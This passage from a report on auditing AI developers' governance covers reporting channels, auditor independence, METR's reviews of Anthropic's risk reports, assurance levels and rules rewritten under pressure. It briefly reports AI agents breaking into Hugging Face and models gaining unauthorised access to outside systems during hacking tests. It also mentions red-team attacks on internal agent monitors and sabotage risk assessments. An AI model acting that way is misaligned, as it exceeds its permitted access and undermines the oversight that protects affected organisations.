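A channel probably receives few reports, so an auditor can follow every one to its outcome. Each file should show when the report arrived, who investigated it, whether that person had an interest in the result, and what changed. The auditor should also compare the files with the board's quarterly papers. If a tester reported that the head of safety had misled the release meeting, but the directors read about "a disagreement over test methods", her warning was softened before it reached them, much as it might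 have been if she had gone through a manager.

The auditor can also submit a test report, after clearing it with one or two people who don't run the channel. The report might describe an invented gap in a release procedure, without accusing a real person. The auditor then times the acknowledgement, checks whether the report reached anyone with a conflict of interest, and looks for attempts to identify the sender. A second test report could concern the head of Compliance, to check whether that person receives it. Afterwards, the auditor should disclose the tests to the staff who handled them, so that they don't start dismissing real reports as tests.

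A confidential survey reaches people who never used the channel. An outside firm could ask whether staff know how to report, whether they would expect a fair hearing, and whether they kept a serious safety concern to themselves in the past year. It shouldn't publish results for very small teams, where a manager could guess who gave which answer. The people most afraid of retaliation may not respond, so a low response rate from the safety team would be a warning sign.

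The hardest test is to review what later happened to people who reported. The auditor compares their pay, promotions and departures over two years with those of similar colleagues. Suppose six people reported and three left, in a company where 15% of comparable staff leave over the same period. If reporting made no difference, three or more of the six would leave about 5% of the time. This is a reason to investigate each departure, but it doesn't prove retaliation, because unhappy employees may be more likely both to report and to leave. The auditor can include anonymous reporters only if they identify themselves.

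OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers who wrote to its board committee in October shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Tomek Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The lawmakers' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators.

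In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI responded that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

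Both sides could be partly right. A company may have a sound rule on confidential information and apply it more strictly to people who have annoyed management. To check this, the auditor would collect every breach of the same rule over two years, remove the names, and ask someone independent what penalty each deserved. If staff who had never raised a concern got a warning for similar conduct, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. SB 53 may help the three only a little, because it does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. Complaints they made to their own managers might qualify.

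### When nobody reports anything

A reporting log may be empty because staff have nothing to report, because they settle their concerns in ordinary meetings, or because they don't trust the channel. A company may present the empty log as good news in any of these cases.

Suppose one company has a single serious concern that goes unresolved during the year, and the person who has it is 50% likely to use the reporting channel. The channel's log will be empty half the time. Another company has ten such concerns, but its staff are so wary that each concern has only a 5% chance of being reported. If they decide independently, the chance of an empty log is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The second company is slightly more likely to have an empty log, despite having ten times as many concerns.

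The survey can help distinguish these companies. If 30 of 200 respondents say they kept a serious concern to themselves in a year with no reports, staff probably distrust the channel or don't know about it. The auditor can also search exit interviews and team chats for concerns that never reached the log. A rise in reports after a company improves its channel may be a good sign, since it may mean that more staff know about the channel or trust it.

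From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will contain only anonymised, combined information, so it may not show which company's staff went to the state. AIWI argues that developers should themselves publish evidence that their channels work.

### Staff doubts in the press

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The Axios report, published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives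 would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to allow for more security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the specific fear about profits.

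The report is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies and that some people were willing to describe them to a journalist. It is much weaker evidence of how common the doubts are, because its two dozen sources are a small, self-selected group and some are outside the companies. It also doesn't establish whether the employees had tried an internal channel. Some may have reported their concerns without result, while others may have thought a compliance line was the wrong place to argue that the company should stop training.

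The internal routes may have worked. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned publicly in September, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, senior people already share the worry, and the companies are continuing for other reasons. Marks named commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and a better hotline would not change either.

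The reporting logs from the months before the article would help distinguish between these explanations. If they were empty, staff had probably chosen not to use the channel. If they held dozens of reports that Compliance had closed as properly made business decisions, staff had used the channel without success. The auditor should not try to find out who spoke to Axios, because a search for the sources would frighten the people who need to trust the channel. The auditor could instead use the next confidential survey to ask all staff whether they had raised such doubts internally and what happened when they did.

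## Who audits AI developers, what they may see and what they have found

Staff will answer such a survey honestly only if they trust whoever reads the answers. That could be an employee in internal audit, an accountant from an outside firm or a researcher at a nonprofit organisation. The choice of auditor also affects which records the company will hand over, how well the auditor understands them, and what the auditor stands to lose by criticising the company.

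### Employees, outside firms or a mixture

A developer can employ its own internal auditors (in-house), pay an outside firm to do all the work (outsourced), or employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits (co-sourced). In all three cases the findings go to the board, and the company decides whether anyone else reads them.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
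|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from management | Weakest, because pay, promotion and shares all come from the company | Specialists can contradict management, but an employee picks them and sets their questions | Good from day to day, weaker when the contract is up for renewal |
| Knowledge of the company | Best | Good, if the employees stay involved | Poor in the first year |
| Knowledge of AI | Depends on whom the company can hire | Can change with the subject of the audit | Depends on the firm |
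| Security | No outsider sees the records | A few vetted outsiders see some of them | Another organisation holds sensitive records and may attract thieves |

At the invented company, an in-house auditor might have heard at lunch that the release system accepted "pending" as an approval, while an outside firm would have had to ask the release manager the right question to learn this. But the in-house auditor would have to defend the "high" rating to a head of product she would still meet every week. If the company pays her partly in shares, a finding that delays a launch could also cost her money.

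Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. An employee paid in shares can't meet that standard. A board could come closer to meeting it by paying internal auditors in cash, with no bonus tied to launches or the share price.

Co-sourcing probably suits most developers best, because ordinary auditors can do most of a governance audit and technical questions come up only at certain points. For the faulty filter, the in-house team could trace the approvals and hire a biosecurity specialist for a week to compare the safety team's report with its raw results. The chief audit executive might be tempted to hire someone agreeable, so the board committee should approve the choice.

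External evaluators such as METR work outside internal audit and publish at least some of their findings.

### Reading rooms, tiers of access and redactions

Auditors sometimes need documents that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields, such as letting only some of the audit team read certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In a secure reading room, the auditor typically works on a company computer with no outside connection and leaves without copies.

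This protects the secret but makes the finding harder to defend later. If management disputes the finding in October, the auditor can't reopen the July email that supports it. One solution is for the company to keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor read, and for the auditor to take away a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

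For material too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues mention summaries written by AI. Such summaries are risky as governance evidence. In the invented case, the decisive document was one short message from the head of safety, which a summary of a month's correspondence could easily leave out. The auditor should at least be able to see a random sample of the originals.

Companies have some reason for caution, since auditors can be hacked. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

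Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes them:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
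| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. These terms followed a difficult negotiation, and Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

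Some of these limits matter more to a governance auditor than to someone testing a model. Risk assessment teams don't normally read board papers or executives' bonus terms, so METR may not see them either. The bar on privileged information could also hide evidence of who knew what about an incident. If a company asks its lawyers to investigate, their interview notes and draft conclusions may be privileged. The auditor should ask for the original emails and logs, which usually don't become privileged just because a lawyer collects them later.

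Developers can also restrict interviews. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A promise of privacy may not reassure all of them, since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR.

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the hidden passages matter to its conclusion. In its recent work at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Such a disclosure is a useful warning, but readers still can't judge the hidden evidence.

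Staff can find problems while gathering records for an outsider, before the outsider reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The invented company's incomplete release register caused the same problem of missed records.

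### When the company chooses and pays

An audit firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never threatens it. The developer can also influence the audit earlier, when it chooses the firm. If it asks four firms for proposals and hires the one whose plan leaves out the board, the report may be accurate and still miss the main problem.

METR charges developers no fee for its assessments and is funded by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. It secured around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to offend a developer.

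But METR would still lose its access, without which it can't assess a company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The summary also reports that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

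In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

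The comparison with banks does seem too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which address part of the criticism because Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings. But Anthropic still chose METR, and the published terms don't appear to stop it from ending the arrangement.

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A board could take a simpler step straight away by appointing the auditor itself for a fixed term of, say, four years, and promising to publish the reasons if the appointment ends early.

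### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor given a few documents and one given months of access can both report finding no serious problems. To help readers tell such reports apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, and people may come to grade METR's own reviews on this scale.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The paper defines them in general terms, and the last column below applies them to the invented company's releases:

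| Level | What the audit involves | What the auditor might conclude about release approvals |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The company has an approval rule, and the file it supplied for this model contains a signature |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Two of 12 releases lacked prior approval, according to logs and interviews that the auditor chose |
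| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, with more of the company's systems, processes and risks in view | The rule works throughout the company, including for models that only staff use |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Nobody has hidden a release or faked an approval on a scale that matters |

An AAL-1 audit can establish very little about governance. The auditor of the invented company might see the signature on the May release but never learn that the signature came two days late. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A useful governance audit needs something like AAL-2, because the auditor has to choose the records and question people about them.

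According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the missing February release suggests why. The auditor found it by comparing the register with the deployment logs, assuming the logs were accurate. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to establish that nobody had altered the logs and that no model was running on computers they didn't cover. This would require records the company can't change, an independent way to monitor its hardware, and enough qualified people for ongoing monitoring.

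Governance may be the hardest part to bring up to the top level. A model leaves traces on a computer whenever it runs, but two executives can agree to a launch in an unrecorded conversation, and even perfect logs would then show only what happened afterwards.

### Scores for the published frameworks

Reviewers who have no access can still read what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. For each company, the study gives a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

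Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark alone doesn't explain the low scores.

The gap between the typical company and that composite was widest in governance:

| Subject | Result |
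|---|---|
| Governance as a whole | Median of 20%, against 75% for the best existing practices combined |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median of 0%; Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each |
| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% |
| A board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver scored 90% each; nobody else scored above 25% |

One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risks. If so, most companies had not adopted governance practices that were already available. Another explanation is that governance commitments are easy to write down. A developer could raise its score by adding a paragraph about a committee that had not yet met.

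The study scored what the companies had written rather than what they did. OpenAI scored 90% for how well it described its committee, but outsiders still don't know when that committee heard about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach. A company with a low score may still have a diligent committee that its framework doesn't mention. An auditor could use the scores to decide where to look first. At a company with 0% for internal audit, for example, the auditor would ask who else checks the safety team's reports.

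The scores are also based on the 2025 frameworks. Since then, Anthropic has revised its framework and disclosed a board committee for safety and risk, and OpenAI has added a second framework. Some of the results above would probably be different today.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, METR has gone beyond scoring documents and compared the company's published arguments with some of the evidence behind them, starting with its arguments about sabotage. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

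For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. METR broadly accepted the report's conclusion, disputed parts of its argument, and on balance considered the redactions justified. Anthropic published the review alongside one by its own staff. METR cautioned that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

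This was a technical review, mostly about what the models could and would do. It has some limited value for governance because Anthropic let outsiders read the unredacted argument and published their criticism. METR followed a similar procedure for a later model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

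METR was harsher in May 2026 about the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI that automates research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up of research short of full automation.

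By August, Anthropic had written a new risk report with an updated threshold for automated research. METR reviewed two parts of it on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording and improved a method after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

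Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why the difference in access matters for governance. Its misalignment chapter describes the review process that takes place before staff use a model internally. A reader with only the report can judge how that process is designed, but not whether staff followed it. The chapter also includes an assessment of its argument by Claude, Anthropic's model. This assessment may catch errors, but it can hardly count as independent.

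METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on automated research, with access to the private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up.

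That last finding is directly relevant to governance because it concerns the honesty of the company's public disclosures. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. The authors may have finished the text before the newest data arrived, or read uncertain data more cautiously than METR did. An auditor could compare each draft with the figures available at the time and ask whether anyone objected to the wording.

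### The assessment of research acceleration

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a larger study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

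METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, a combined benchmark score, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

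Readers can check only part of METR's evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR remained free to share its main conclusions.

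Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

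McCandlish's argument is reasonable for data on training methods but much weaker for governance evidence, because a competitor would learn little about training from the date a committee received a report. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and so is responsible for the policy that contains the threshold. An auditor would want to know who approved the redactions and whether that person had an interest in how the evidence looked.

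Most of METR's results are technical, but several lead to questions for a governance auditor:

| Result | Kind | Question for a governance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Technical | Who inside the company tracks the rate, and what must they do when it rises? |
| The July models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Technical, with consequences for decisions | Who decided that they had not, and when did the directors hear of the doubt? |
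| The public August report understated the acceleration | Governance | Who approved the wording, and what had the private version told the board? |
| Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Governance | Did the directors read METR's full report? |
| METR did not check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety | Governance | Who dropped the check, and why? |

The last row relies on Bot Mutiny, a secondary account, which reports that Anthropic dropped this planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Companies often claim to give safety work enough resources, and the European Code requires its signatories to do so. Measuring the share of computing power used for safety work would give outsiders some of the best evidence available to them. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withdraw the check, such as the commercial sensitivity of its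 compute figures, but it could still show those figures to its board's safety committee.

METR had considerably deeper access in this study than in its earlier reviews, and in that respect the study resembles AAL-2. But METR studied only the speed of research, so the report does not assess how Anthropic makes decisions.

### Has anyone published a full governance audit?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full governance audit of an AI developer. METR lists evaluations of models, reviews of risk reports, incident investigations and attacks on monitoring systems, but no examination that covers decision rights, escalation and board oversight together.

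METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the information from these companies that mattered to METR's conclusions was redacted. That compares well with the November study, although different kinds of data were requested for the two studies.

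Other work examined safeguards at the system level. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. A governance auditor could then track each repair to completion.

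Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to internal and external reviews of its compliance. No report from such a review appears to be public. Companies in any industry rarely publish internal audit reports, so reviews may have taken place, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. Anthropic could fix this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the reviewer's name, the scope, the dates and the number of serious findings.

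The embedded evaluators may produce something closer to a governance audit. In the pledge that Gyges quotes, Amodei assigned them to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which amounts to a compliance review. METR could do part of this without seeing board papers, for example by checking that a safety review came before the first internal use of each model.

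## Why practice departs from written governance, and what audits miss

A compliance review can establish whether staff followed the rules over some past period, but it can't guarantee that they will keep following them or that the rules will stay the same. Practice tends to depart from written governance in four ways: a launch date cuts into the time for safety work, a reorganisation leaves no one responsible for a duty, the company rewrites a rule when it starts to constrain decisions, or a committee exists mainly to make the company look respectable.

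### Launch pressure

Launch pressure usually cuts safety work short without anyone deciding to skip a step. The company fixes the date first, earlier work overruns, and the safety team gets whatever time remains. Suppose the invented company plans 15 working days of testing for a model, the engineers deliver it nine days late, and the launch date doesn't move. The testers drop their slowest tests, and the head of safety signs the same form as usual. An auditor who checks only the form will pass the release, but comparing planned with actual testing days over the last ten launches would show that testing time is being cut.

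Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case from another industry. The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, described heavy pressure to keep up with a rival Airbus model and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots turned out to need simulator training. The aircraft carried new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and it did so wrongly before both crashes. The committee's findings and Boeing's own statements show how far several pieces of bad news travelled:

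| Information | Who had it | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing test and engineering staff | Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The engineers who designed it | The chief project engineer told investigators that he had not known |
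| A cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Engineers, from 2017 | According to Boeing, senior leaders learned of it only after the first crash |
| Tired workers were making mistakes on the production line | Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory | In June 2018 he urged the programme's general manager to halt production, which continued |

Pierson's warning about the factory reached someone who could act on it, but the facts about MCAS and the alert stayed at lower levels. Even an auditor who couldn't judge the software could have found that gap by asking each person who had approved MCAS to explain from memory what it relied on, then asking its designers the same question.

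Gomez and colleagues also use the 737 MAX to show that staff may ignore documented procedures, but the FAA material they cite dates from 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight. That material is better evidence about Boeing's factories in 2024 than about why senior people knew so little before the crashes.

Developers don't always give in to launch pressure. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it also committed a large, ongoing amount of computing power to new monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much as the work being monitored. However, that decision followed a public embarrassment, so an auditor would learn more from a launch that nobody outside the company was watching.

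### Duties without an owner

In 2017, Equifax gave everyone on a mailing list the duty to fix a dangerous software flaw. The House Oversight Committee's December 2018 report describes the failure. On 8 March, the Department of Homeland Security warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. The next day, Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling anyone responsible for Struts to install the patch within 48 hours, as company policy required. Nobody patched the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers entered through it in May, stayed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million people.

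The committee criticised the company's unclear lines of authority. The head of security reported to the chief legal officer, while another executive ran the systems that needed patching. A Senate subcommittee added in 2019 that the developer who knew the website used Struts was not on the mailing list.

Equifax's auditors had looked past the written policy and found the weakness. Their 2015 internal audit counted more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities and described a process that relied on an honour system. According to the Senate subcommittee, Equifax never ran a follow-up audit to check that management had fixed the problem.

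A reorganisation can open the same kind of gap at an AI developer. OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework gave the technical work on catastrophic risk to one group, the Preparedness team. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The news came out on 11 July 2026, the day agents began to break into Hugging Face, though nothing public connects the two events.

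In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in other teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI had called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing. But a spokesperson then told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

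Constantin notes that nobody disputes how the work was divided among senior staff, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. So the disagreement is largely about whether people who share a manager but work in different groups are still a team. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He has a point, since safety staff who work alongside the engineers may hear of a problem weeks earlier. But when each subject has a separate owner, there is a risk that nobody considers the subjects together.

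An auditor needn't settle what to call the arrangement. The duties in the 2023 framework make a good checklist, although OpenAI has since replaced that version and a lapsed duty may not be a breach:

| Duty of the Preparedness team in 2023 | Who may hold it now | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for each type of risk | The research leader for that subject | Whether any planned test lapsed in July or August |
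| Forecast risks | Not public | Who wrote the latest forecast, and when |
| Combine the evidence in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group | Possibly Jain | Whether the reports kept arriving and still covered every subject |
| Recommend changes so that OpenAI can plan ahead | Not public | Whether anyone has made such a recommendation since July |

The auditor could also ask the three research leaders, separately, who would handle a model that hacked into a laboratory to steal biological data. Three different answers would reveal a gap in responsibility, even if the organisation chart shows none.

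The new vice-president's post after the July merger covers both research and safety teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Under the European Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research. If OpenAI has given the new vice-president both jobs, it can't rely on the Code's presumption and would have to show that its own arrangement suits its risks. If Jain or someone else does the monitoring, the auditor should find out whether that person reports to the vice-president.

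### Rules rewritten when they begin to bind

Until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states became a recommendation, though Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

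Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post on the same day, writing that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. In the policy, it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It was unusually candid that it changed the rule because it expected that it might not be able to comply.

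Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning commitments that people had relied on. In a second post, he argues that outsiders can only trust the company, because it can change the new text at any time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that accompany it.

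Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable as they studied the text. In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would make it lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use an escape clause, a footnote that already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they consider the most honest choice. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences of admitting it would be so burdensome.

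These are good arguments for a different rule, but the timing still deserves attention. Anthropic has relaxed or replaced a requirement close to the moment it applied on at least three occasions, which its update log (2026) and the policy's changelog document:

| Change | What was happening | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of every three | The latest tests had finished three days late | Rushed tests were of lower quality |
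| May 2025: a security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic applied the standard to its models for the first time that month | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat came from large numbers of users |
| February 2026: one higher threshold for automated research replaces two | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that ruling out the lower one was "becoming increasingly difficult" | Fixed capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected |

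Each reason is plausible by itself, and a company that never revised its rules would end up following bad ones. The lower research threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model, and the company was already publishing sabotage reports that did much of this. Some later changes also made the policy stricter. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

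An auditor could compare the date each change was first drafted with the dates of the test results to judge whether the company was learning or evading its own rule. The board papers should show whether directors knew which planned models the old rule would have delayed. The company could also apply the old rule on paper for a year after replacing it and report to the board whenever the two versions led to different decisions. None of this would establish whether Anthropic is right about competitors, because that requires judging the industry rather than the company's records.

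A difficult case has already arisen under the new text. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a document dated the day before, the company concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both can be true because the announcement was about the company's expected progress and the document was about a single model.

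The difference matters because Anthropic's July version requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or if the trust requests a review. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without needing an outside review, unless the trust asked for one. In the same version, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it will soon have a model that has crossed the threshold and clearly leads its competitors. An auditor should ask who decided, after 10 November, whether Anthropic had that lead, and on what evidence.

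OpenAI has also rewritten its rules. In April 2025 it replaced a ban on releasing any model above "medium" risk with a more flexible approach that considered what rivals had already released, which split safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 it began another rewrite after the Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The August changes to its practices mostly tightened security, so rules don't always get weaker when they change under pressure.

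### Structures kept for show

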